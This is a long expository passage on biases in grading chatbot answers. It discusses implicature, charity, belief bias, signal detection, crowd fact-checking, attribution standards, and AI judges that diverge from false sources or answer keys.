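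The philosopher Paul Grice explained why people can usually supply what a speaker leaves out. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he used the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol, "There is a garage round the corner." He hasn't said that the garage is open, but she can work out that he thinks it may be, because she assumes he is trying to help and his remark would be beside the point if he believed the garage was closed. He can also expect her to reason this way. Grice traced such inferences to general expectations that speakers give as much information as the conversation needs, don't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, keep to the point and express themselves clearly.

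The chatbot's answer about sugar also carries an implicature. The parent wanted to know about sweets, and "trials have not found an effect" would be an odd reply unless it meant "probably not". A grader who records "probably not" as part of the claim has read the answer correctly, even though it doesn't include the word "no". She doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything, because people read its replies as conversation and a careful reader will draw the inference either way.

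### Charity towards a fluent mistake

Philosophers have defended a bolder kind of filling in, called the principle of charity. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a completely unfamiliar language. If the translation makes the speakers assert obvious absurdities, the linguist should suspect the translation before concluding that the speakers are foolish.

Donald Davidson extended the principle to all interpretation in the 1970s. An interpreter can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what he believes, or find out what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson proposed that she start by assuming most of his beliefs are true. Since she can judge what is true only by her own beliefs, she has to assume that he mostly agrees with her. In one of Davidson's examples, a man watches a two-masted boat called a ketch sail past and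 says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. If the man has good eyesight and a clear view, he is unlikely to have misjudged the position of the mast, so his companion should probably conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently.

Suppose the chatbot adds that, in the sugar trials, "the researchers knew which children had eaten sugar, but the parents did not." This is false of the trials in the 1995 meta-analysis, where the research staff didn't know either. But a grader who has worked on clinical trials knows that somebody has to keep a list of who received what. She takes "the researchers" to mean whoever kept the list, which makes the sentence true, and marks it accurate. A less experienced grader who checked the sentence against the meta-analysis would mark it wrong. The expert missed the error because she knew enough about trials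 to find a charitable reading.

If a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and graders repair half of those errors by supplying what the output left out, they will report 90 percent accuracy instead of 80. An interpreter who is trying to understand a speaker may assume that he is right, but a grader can't start from that assumption because she is trying to find out whether the model is right.

Davidson's argument doesn't require that of her. It concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole, and he accepted that people make mistakes which an interpreter can explain. A grader has to assume that the model uses "sugar" and "parents" as other writers of English do, or she couldn't understand the answer, but she doesn't have to assume that any particular sentence about the trials is true. A language model can easily write a fluent but false sentence, so she doesn't need to look for a hidden meaning that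 would make it true.

### A line between inference and imputation

To tell the two apart, a grader can ask whether a careful reader from the answer's intended audience would supply the same thing, even if that reader disagreed with her about the subject. If so, she may count it as part of the claim. If it depends on her own opinion or specialist knowledge, she is imputing it and should treat it as unstated. The inference about the garage passes this test because everybody knows that garages sell petrol. The expert's reading of "the researchers" fails because most parents would never think of the person with the list. The test's weakness is that it also passes anything the audience supplies because of a false belief they all share.

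Vague answers are hard to grade. Suppose the parent asks whether sugar makes children hyperactive and the chatbot replies only, "It affects some children more than others." A believer might take this to mean that sugar has a strong effect on many children, while a sceptic might take it to mean that hardly any are affected. Both could give the answer full marks for accuracy. Under the rule, both should read it as claiming only that sugar makes at least some children more hyperactive. They can infer that much from the question, but the chatbot didn't say how many children are affected or how strongly, so the graders shouldn't fill that in. The trials don't support this claim, and the graders should score it instead of the version each of them finds most plausible. If the form also asks whether the answer is informative, they can mark it down there for being vague.

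Suppose a chatbot answers, "Trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive, so parents who report it are seeing what they expect to see." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the parents may have seen real excitement that came from a birthday party. The chatbot is assuming there is no other explanation, since its argument needs that assumption, so a grader may count the assumption as part of the answer. She may also know of the 1994 experiment on mothers' expectations, which is evidence for the conclusion. She can use it to judge whether the conclusion is true, but she should leave it out when judging the chatbot's reasoning, because the chatbot gave no evidence about expectations.

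In mathematics, a writer may leave out a step that the intended reader can easily supply. Experts are likely to misjudge which steps those are because of the curse of knowledge. A developer would do better to ask a few of the intended readers than to have experts guess what those readers can supply.

### Reading reasons into a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people may read this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in such a text influence later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from reasoning texts that two models had written for easy school mathematics problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the removed sentence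 had influenced it.

The researchers gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences, when removed, had changed a later sentence, and showed participants the change. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People with a background in science or mathematics did no better than others, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

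In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence reads, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing a more obvious choice, the sentence in which the model repeats the length of the sprints, made no difference, perhaps because the problem also gave the length.

This might seem to be imputation, in which readers credit the model with the reasons they would have had themselves. Many participants evidently shared a mistaken idea of what mattered and weren't simply guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right only 40 percent of the time. On texts by one of the models, Qwen3-32B, participants scored 21 percent, which is worse than guessing.

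But Levy and colleagues did not measure where that idea came from. Participants may have picked the sentence that looked most like the later one, which requires no view about how to solve the problem. The task was also unusual. Removing a sentence may have no effect because the same information appears elsewhere, and few people have practice predicting that. The study therefore shows that people find these texts hard to interpret and often make the same mistakes, but not that they impute their own reasons to the model. Researchers could test that by having participants solve the problem first, then checking whether their wrong choices match their own methods.

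## Belief bias: judging by agreement when the claim is understood

The sugar grader showed belief bias when she understood the chatbot's sentence but ticked "not supported" because she disagreed with it. Psychologists have studied this error mostly with short logic problems that have an undisputed right answer. Their experiments show how strong the bias can be and what kind of mistake it is, though none involved grading AI outputs.

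### A logic problem about cigarettes

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, set the pattern for later work. They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles. The students had to assume that everything in each passage was true and decide whether a conclusion followed from its two premises.

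In one problem, the premises are "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive," and the proposed conclusion is "Some addictive things are not cigarettes." Almost everybody believes this conclusion, but it doesn't follow. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the inexpensive ones can't be, but hardly anybody believes that.

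Each student judged one problem of each kind in the first two experiments and two of each kind in the third. The table gives the percentage of conclusions they accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

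In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the passage. A group in the second experiment saw only the premises and did much the same, so the passages had not simply distracted students from the logic. In the third, the researchers stressed that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, but students still accepted two thirds of the believable conclusions that were invalid.

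Misreading is unlikely to explain the bias. People sometimes reverse a premise, so that "all dogs are animals" becomes "all animals are dogs", but Evans and colleagues used only premises that mean the same when reversed. However, they did not ask students to restate the premises, so they couldn't completely rule out misreading.

In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers to the problem with a valid but unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who accepted it, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. The students who went by belief may have paid little attention to the premises or made up a justification afterwards.

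Developers may not be able to solve the problem by testing graders and dismissing the biased ones, because the same person may follow the logic on one item and her beliefs on the next. In the third experiment, each student saw two problems with valid but unbelievable conclusions, and the answer to one hardly predicted the answer to the other. Of the 16 students who accepted the first conclusion, nine accepted the second, compared with eight of the 16 who had rejected the first.

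Belief also made more difference when the conclusion was invalid. Evans and colleagues offered three possible reasons:

- People may accept a conclusion they like without checking it, and check the logic only when they dislike it.
- They may think a conclusion "follows" if the premises merely don't rule it out.
- The unbelievable conclusions may have been too mild. An independent group rated them, on average, only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale, while they rated the believable ones close to the top.

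### Separating accuracy from leniency

How often someone accepts a bad argument depends on how well she can tell good arguments from bad ones and on how willing she is to say yes. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid arguments a person accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of invalid ones she accepts. The theory assumes that each argument gives her an impression of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the impressions vary in a bell curve around each average, and the curves overlap. She says yes whenever an impression exceeds her threshold. Two formulas then describe her performance:

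d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the averages of the two curves, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell valid from invalid. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. She is lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive.

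Suppose a grader accepts 93 percent of sound answers and 69 percent of flawed ones when she agrees with the conclusion, and 69 percent of sound answers and 31 percent of flawed ones when she has no opinion. d′ is about 1 in both cases, so according to the theory she is equally good at telling sound answers from flawed ones. Only her criterion differs, at 0 when she has no opinion and −1 when she agrees. This shift narrows the gap between her acceptance rates from 38 points to 24, which makes her seem worse at spotting flaws in answers she agrees with.

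For the students' answers in the third Plymouth experiment, the formulas give a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.89 for believable conclusions, and a d′ of 1.63 and a c of 0.74 for unbelievable ones. The students were far more lenient towards conclusions they believed and seem to have judged them less accurately. However, these figures pool the answers of 32 people who judged only two problems of each kind, and pooling people who differ can distort d′.

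### Does belief make people worse at spotting flaws?

For decades most theories held that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. The main evidence was the difference in percentages, which can be misleading, as the grader's 24 and 38 points show. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) describe how the dispute developed in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. In 2000 Klauer, Musch and Naumer criticised the usual analysis and proposed a different statistical model, but their results were still consistent with belief affecting accuracy. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief has no effect on accuracy.

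Dube and his colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the "very sure" answers as acceptances sets a strict threshold, and counting the hesitant ones as well sets a looser one. Each threshold gives a different pair of hit and false alarm rates, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. If belief changed accuracy, believable and unbelievable arguments would lie on different curves, but they lay at different points on the same curve. Dube and his colleagues concluded that belief only makes people more willing to say "valid".

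Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the data could be interpreted another way. A believable conclusion might make every argument for it seem stronger, whether valid or not, while the person's threshold stays the same. That would move the hit and false alarm rates along the same curve as a change in threshold would, so the standard model can't distinguish the two.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to determine whether belief makes arguments seem stronger or makes people more willing to call them valid. They gave 40 students only believable conclusions and another 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief made arguments seem stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups would say "valid" equally often. The group with believable conclusions said it more often, which favours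 a shift in willingness. This reasoning assumes that people have no fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should seem. But all the students had first practised on four abstract problems, which could have given both groups the same standard.

To study accuracy, Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. Their measure of sensitivity, which is similar to d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the data favoured almost no difference by about seven to one. They also found that yes-or-no answers are usually enough to estimate sensitivity without confidence ratings.

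An overall difference near zero can hide effects in particular conditions. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy on complex problems but not on simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias*, which summarises their results, reports that the effect on accuracy also depended on higher cognitive ability and unlimited time. Perhaps people who can check an argument do so mainly when they doubt its conclusion. If so, accuracy might vary most with opinion among able graders who have plenty of time.

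This distinction matters to a developer because a stricter pass mark can offset leniency but can't restore accuracy that graders have lost. Leniency is still harmful. The grader who accepts 69 percent of flawed answers because she likes their conclusions passes more than twice as many as she would if she had no opinion.

Comparing answers may reduce belief bias in some cases. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* found no belief bias when participants saw two arguments together and picked the valid one. When participants could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. Graders often choose between two chatbot answers. If both answers reach the same conclusion, leniency towards that conclusion helps both and should mostly cancel out. If the grader agrees with only one answer, leniency helps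 only that answer.

### Political arguments, good and bad

A chatbot's answer usually gives evidence that makes a conclusion more or less likely, and is rarely a syllogism. People may disagree strongly about the conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) used arguments of this kind in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. The arguments were not written by AI, but rating them is a lot like grading a chatbot's answer.

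*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments in which participants first rated eight political claims from "extremely false" to "extremely true". The claims included "Abortion should be legal" and others about climate change, gun control, private prisons and fracking. Participants then rated the quality of one argument about each claim, from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". In the first two experiments, the arguments were either good or bad. The good ones gave statistics or explained a cause, while the bad ones mostly restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the experiments, 49 people had compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

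In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but they also rated arguments they agreed with higher than arguments they disagreed with. The effect of belief was roughly three times as large as the effect of argument quality. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think that those beliefs were supposed to affect their ratings. So in the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were the same.

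The third experiment compared good arguments with two kinds of bad ones, in a sample with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some bad arguments relied on an authority's endorsement. Others were inconsistent, with evidence against the conclusion placed between two pieces of evidence for it. For example, an argument for legal abortion might include the claim that abortions are safe, then the objection that they make human life seem disposable, then the claim that women have rights over their own bodies. Participants rated good arguments highest and appeals to authority lowest.

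The inconsistent arguments also provided the clearest evidence of bias. For each topic, the researchers had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning version from essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants rated the version that matched their politics higher. In the other comparisons, people might have held a belief because they already found such arguments convincing, but that can't easily explain why they preferred one arrangement of the same evidence to another.

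In a companion study, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) tested 152 Americans using the six-point quality scale. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the quality rating by about 0.325 points, so the six steps from one end to the other changed it by 1.95 points. The largest difference between types of argument, from appeals to authority to good arguments, was 1.45 points.

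The main result, that belief matters more than quality, therefore comes from comparing people at opposite extremes. Someone who finds a claim slightly false is only two steps from someone who finds it slightly true, a difference of 0.65 points, which is less than half the effect of quality. Worse arguments would also have increased the effect of quality. A grader with a mild opinion would probably give more weight to an answer's quality than to her own view, but a grader with a strong opinion might not.

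Even so, other studies find the same bias. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, 2026) gave 840 British adults identical arguments about immigration in two experiments. People favourable towards immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants did the reverse.

### Were the raters adding evidence of their own?

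A participant who believes in gun control might read a weak argument for it, remember better evidence, and credit the argument with that evidence, which would be imputation. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea. After 112 people had rated arguments, they took a surprise memory test that mixed statements from the arguments with new ones, and rated how sure they were that they had seen each one before. If people had been filling in supporting evidence, they should have wrongly recognised new statements that suited their beliefs.

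For good arguments, belief made no consistent difference to what people thought they had read. For inconsistent arguments, it raised their confidence that they had read a statement by only 0.24 points on a six-point scale, whether the statement was old or new. Quality ratings varied by 1.2 points with belief and by 0.68 points between good and inconsistent arguments. This suggests that most of the effect was not imputation. But the test doesn't exclude imputation altogether, because a person can give an argument credit for something she knows without later believing that she read it there.

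### The same ratings, analysed two ways

An analysis of average ratings suggests that people are no worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when they agree with the conclusion. In the companion studies, the gap between the average ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same whatever people believed.

In a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann report different results from two analyses of the same ratings. The usual linear model showed no interaction between belief and argument quality. When they reduced each rating to "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory, people with stronger beliefs about the claims were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Research on syllogisms had led the researchers to expect the opposite.

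The two methods can disagree because the same gap in percentages can produce different values of d′. If people approve of 60 percent of good arguments and 40 percent of bad ones, d′ is 0.51. If they approve of 95 and 75 percent, the gap is still 20 points but d′ is 0.97. Deans-Browne and Singmann left open which method suits everyday arguments. Depending on the method, a developer could therefore conclude from the same scores either that graders' opinions make them less discerning or that they don't.

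### Crowds checking politicians' statements

Checking political statements is closer to AI grading, because crowd workers score single statements for truth and researchers can compare their scores with those of professionals. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, recruited about 600 American workers to judge 120 statements by US politicians and 60 by Australian ones. Workers used a search engine that excluded the professional fact-checkers' verdicts, and had to cite a web page as evidence for each judgment. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, with three, six or 101 levels.

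Individual workers agreed very little, scoring between 0.07 and 0.13 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Averaging ten judgments helped a great deal. The averages could not reliably separate neighbouring labels such as "false" and "barely true", but when the researchers merged the six expert labels for the American statements into two, the averages separated the truer half from the falser half well. Using the most common answer worked less well than using the mean, and tended to make false statements look truer than they were.

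Workers' political views made a modest difference to how well they separated clearly true statements from clearly false ones. Roitero and colleagues found that liberals scored 0.45 points higher than conservatives on this measure (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.88), which is about a third of the typical spread within either group. The party that workers identified with made no significant difference.

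This result measures accuracy and doesn't show whether workers favoured their own side. That requires comparing how workers with different politics judge the same statements. La Barbera and colleagues did so in *Crowdsourcing Truthfulness* (2020) and found that workers tended to trust statements that matched their own views, even ones that experts had marked as false. Averaging can remove some of this bias if a crowd's opinions balance out, but the opinions in Roitero's sample wouldn't have, because 47 percent of workers leaned towards the Democrats and 22.5 percent chose the Republicans.

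Shared errors also come from sources other than politics. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws and colleagues found that workers generally overestimated how true statements were, and that their belief in science and their overconfidence could also affect their judgments. Some biases made judgments more accurate. This could happen if, for example, a worker's distrust of a politician offset the worker's general tendency to believe what they read. Still, Soprano concludes in *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), a doctoral thesis on crowd fact-checking, that non-experts' judgments often align with those of experts.

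A worker would show belief bias in the strict sense if she accepted a statement because she liked it, even though she could see that the evidence was against it. Not all of the political differences are of this kind, because the workers had to judge truth and some may have honestly relied on mistaken beliefs.

### When a prior belief is a good reason for doubt

Some researchers object that using prior beliefs to judge an argument need not be a bias. If a chatbot told a doctor that a common vitamin cures every cancer, she would be right to doubt both the claim and the chatbot before looking at any evidence. Under the Bayesian theory of belief, which describes how a rational person should revise her opinions, failing to doubt them would be a mistake.

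Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question. There is an 80 percent chance that it is reliable, in which case it always answers correctly, and otherwise it answers at random. It will then give a particular answer 90 percent of the time if that answer is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. If p is the probability that a reader gave the answer before hearing it, Bayes' rule gives her new probability that it is true:

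P(true | source gives this answer) = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)]

The same reasoning shows how much she should now trust the source.

| Reader's prior belief in the answer | Belief after hearing it | Trust in the source (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 89% |

Three readers get the same answer from the same source, and all of them reason correctly. The first loses nearly all her trust in the source, while the third trusts it more than before. Someone who saw only their ratings of the source might accuse them of belief bias.

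In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler found that scientists rated research reports as better when the results agreed with what they already believed. His Bayesian analysis indicated that this could be defensible, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a faulty study, but he also gave reasons against judging research this way. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as overall quality of method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had assigned subjects to groups properly. This suggests that graders' opinions affect their answers to narrow questions less than they affect a general score.

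In 2007 Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford applied the idea to everyday arguments, using a Bayesian model in which a person's prior belief, the type of argument and the quality of its evidence should all affect how convincing the argument is. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues accept that the effect of belief in their own experiments isn't necessarily irrational. They suggest that it may be partly rational updating and partly a shortcut in which people judge whether they believe the conclusion instead of evaluating a difficult argument.

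### Where the defence fails

A person can use Bayes' rule to revise a belief, but not to check whether she had good reason to hold it. Suppose the sugar grader is 99 percent sure that sugar makes children hyperactive, and a chatbot tells her that it doesn't. Like the first reader in the table, she gives that answer a prior probability of 1 percent, so her trust in the chatbot should fall from 80 to 7 percent, and she will mark the answer down. Her reasoning is faultless, but the best trials support the answer. The defence justifies a grader's verdict only if she has good grounds for her prior belief, such as a doctor's knowledge of how cancers differ.

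Even a well-founded prior causes problems when a developer combines graders' scores. If five graders mark an answer down because of the same prior belief, treating their scores as independent evidence counts that belief five times.

The defence also fails when the question is about validity instead of truth. In the cigarette problem, whether the conclusion follows from the premises doesn't depend on how likely it is to be true, so people with priors of 1 percent and 99 percent should give the same answer. The same applies when a grader has to judge whether a source supports a claim, and to much of the research on political arguments, because Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

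An unbelievable conclusion can still be a reason to look for a mistake. If a chatbot starts from well-established facts and derives that 1 equals 2, a grader can know that at least one step is wrong before she finds it. But this depends on the premises being true. In the cigarette problem, the premise that no addictive things are inexpensive is false, so valid reasoning can easily lead to a false conclusion, and the student can't judge the logic by whether the conclusion is false.

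A grader who checks carefully only when a conclusion surprises her can still misjudge accuracy. Suppose she scores 100 answers she agrees with and 100 she disagrees with, and 20 in each set contain a flaw. She closely checks the answers she disagrees with and finds 16 of the flaws, but she skims the others and finds only four. She will report that the answers she agrees with are 96 percent accurate and the rest 84 percent, when both sets are 80 percent accurate. A supervisor who reviewed only the flaws she marked would find no mistakes, because all of those flaws are real.

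## Judging support while setting one's own knowledge aside

A grader's opinions should matter less when developers ask only whether a document supports an answer, because she has the evidence in front of her. But she has to ignore what she already knows about the subject, and an expert has more to ignore than other graders do.

### Two cases where truth and support differ

Google's NotebookLM turns documents into podcast-style conversations. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) describe a transcript it made from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The transcript mentions ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. That is true, but the 2017 paper doesn't mention ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet. A grader judging support should mark the claim as unsupported even though she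 knows it is true.

Suppose a model has to turn a database record into a sentence, and the record dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The battle took place in 1620, so "The Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013" is false, but the record fully supports it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave several models false records like this one. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 instead, which was true but unsupported by the record.

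A grader who answered from memory would get all three sentences wrong, accepting the remark about ChatGPT and the date 1620 and rejecting the date 2013. On most items, though, the source is right and the claim matches it, so memory and source lead to the same verdict and nobody can tell which one she used.

### Why developers ask about support

An early example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions at length (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The model had to collect references while it browsed so that people could more easily evaluate its factual accuracy. A grader could then check whether a reliable source supported a claim, instead of working out whether the claim was true.

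OpenAI explained that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, which makes their truth very hard to judge. Checking whether a source supports them is easier and less ambiguous, so graders' verdicts contain less noise. Graders with opposite opinions about a claim should also reach the same verdict on whether the source supports it.

However, graders' opinions can still affect whether they judge a source "reliable", because a reader who is sure that an answer is false will also distrust its source. The sugar grader could dismiss the 1995 meta-analysis as unreliable and then sincerely report that no reliable source supports the chatbot. But if a developer dropped the word "reliable", graders could accept support from unreliable sources. WebGPT sometimes quoted such sources, and OpenAI gives this as one reason it did worse than people on a test of truthfulness.

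Another set of instructions, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), leaves reliability out. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tested it on conversational question answering, summaries and descriptions of tables. In each task, the model is supposed to base its text on a given document, so the grader only has to compare the two.

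In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), raters first saw a question and an answer without the source, and said whether the answer was "interpretable" to them. If it was, they saw the source passage and said whether the answer was attributed to it. Three raters judged each item, which counted as attributable if at least two said yes. The interpretability check screens out answers that a rater can't make sense of, but raters didn't have to restate the answer, so one who confidently misread it would still call it interpretable.

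### How much may a grader know?

A grader can't set aside everything she knows, because she needs some of it to read the source. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that AIS assumes an idealised "generic hearer", while real annotators differ in culture and expertise. In one of their examples, a news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and an AI summary of it says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they would say the article supports the summary. Other readers would find nothing in this passage about winning the Masters, and both groups could be following the instructions.

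Ding and colleagues therefore added a label, "Out-Dependent", for claims that need outside knowledge. If D is the document, E is knowledge of the world and s is the sentence, the label applies when

D ⊭ s and D ∪ E ⊨ s

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies" and ⊭ means "does not imply", so the document alone doesn't establish the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge (E) together do. E excludes knowledge of the language, which a grader may always use. If she decides that the document doesn't support a sentence, she searches the web, and she must cite a reliable page to choose "Out-Dependent". Sentences that the document contradicts and sentences that nothing supports have separate labels. A golf fan can therefore record what she knows about green jackets without attributing it to the article.

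Two graduate students applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 AI summaries. They judged 74 percent of the sentences to be supported by the document, 15 percent to be contradicted or made up, and 9 percent to need outside knowledge. The need for outside knowledge affects a larger share of whole summaries, which averaged about five sentences. If the labels were independent across sentences, about 19 percent of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one sentence that needed outside knowledge and none that was contradicted or made up. Graders would pass these summaries if they allowed outside knowledge and fail them otherwise.

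Ding and colleagues also re-examined labels from an earlier dataset, FaithBench. One of its passages discusses the Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and an AI summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. All the original annotators marked the summary as consistent with the passage, although the passage doesn't give the year and a reader would have to know it or look it up. The annotators may have filled in the year from memory, which is close to imputation, except that they would have been completing the source instead of the output. Or they may not have noticed that the year was missing.

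These labels work only if the document is accurate, because Ding and colleagues assume that it never contradicts the facts. A grader could use them for the podcast's remark about ChatGPT but not for the battle in 2013.

### When the source is false

Kochelka and colleagues used false sources mainly to test whether AI models write less accurately about facts they have reason to disbelieve. They turned questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into short factual records. For most records, they also made a counterfactual version by swapping in other real names, dates and places, and a fictional version by inventing new ones. Nine models put the records into sentences in four languages.

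AI judges (models that score other models' outputs) rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it followed its record. Their instructions were to treat every record as true "even if it is nonsense" and never to penalise implausibility.

Kochelka and colleagues found that one judge, Kimi K3, scored sentences from counterfactual records 0.049 points lower than sentences from factual ones. When another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored the same sentences, the difference was 0.177 points. Because the sentences were the same, the discrepancy must come from the judges. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek might have concluded that the writing models were resisting false information.

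An ordinary check of the judge might not have prevented this. DeepSeek's score was within one point of the human score on 81 percent of 540 outputs. Its weakness was clearer on 108 new outputs, where its agreement with people fell from 0.56 to 0.35 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71.

Kimi gave higher scores than the people did, by 0.35 points for factual records, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This might mean that Kimi favours true statements, but the comparison can't detect whether belief affected the people's scores, because those scores were the yardstick.

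To see why, let b_K be the number of points by which Kimi marks a sentence down just because its record is false, and let b_H be the same for the human annotators. The study can estimate only the difference between them:

b_K − b_H = 0.35 − 0.16 = 0.19

Kimi might be biased against false records by 0.19 and the human annotators not at all, or Kimi by 0.29 and the annotators by 0.10. Kimi might also have no bias, while the annotators favoured false records by 0.19. This last case is possible because the annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew that many of the records were false and may have taken extra care not to penalise them. Each output also had only one final human label, so nobody could compare annotators with different beliefs.

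The AI judges' scores may not have depended on belief either. When asked to classify the sentences, DeepSeek called 45 percent of the counterfactual ones factual, and Kimi called 44 percent of the factual ones counterfactual. DeepSeek scored the sentences it classified as counterfactual only 0.10 points lower than those it classified as factual, and people's scores for the same two groups differed by 0.05 points. For Kimi's two groups, the difference was 0.33 points in Kimi's scores and 0.57 in people's. Neither judge was clearly harsher than people on the sentences it classified as counterfactual. Odd combinations of facts may simply be harder to put into words and to check.

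### AI judges that overrule the answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that AI judges use their own knowledge. They gave 13 AI judges questions, answers and an answer key, and asked whether each answer was correct according to the key. Then they replaced the right key with a wrong one.

One question was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original key was Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The researchers paired each key with one answer that matched it and one that didn't, so they knew the correct verdict in every case. If the key was Joyce John II, the judge should have accepted "Joyce John II" and rejected "Gianluigi Buffon".

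The table shows how often two of the judges accepted an answer that matched a wrong key. A judge that followed the key would score 100 percent.

| Questions | GPT-4o, random key | GPT-4o, plausible key | GPT-5, random key | GPT-5, plausible key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 26.8% | 71.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 14.0% | 60.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| PopQA (mostly "who" questions) | 43.3% | 74.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
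| FreshQA (some answers change over time) | 34.6% | 79.9% | 98.5% | 100% |

With random keys, GPT-4o rejected 86 percent of the science answers that it should have accepted. GPT-5, a later model, almost never made this mistake. Its more common error was accepting the true answer when the key gave a different one, which it did for about 7 percent of the general questions and 8 percent of the science questions with random keys.

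Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models still have the problem. This fits their comparisons of larger and smaller versions of the same model, but GPT-5's results suggest the problem was already small in the best judge they tested. Models that reason before they answer also did better. With random keys on the general questions, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-30B and by seven for the version that reasons first.

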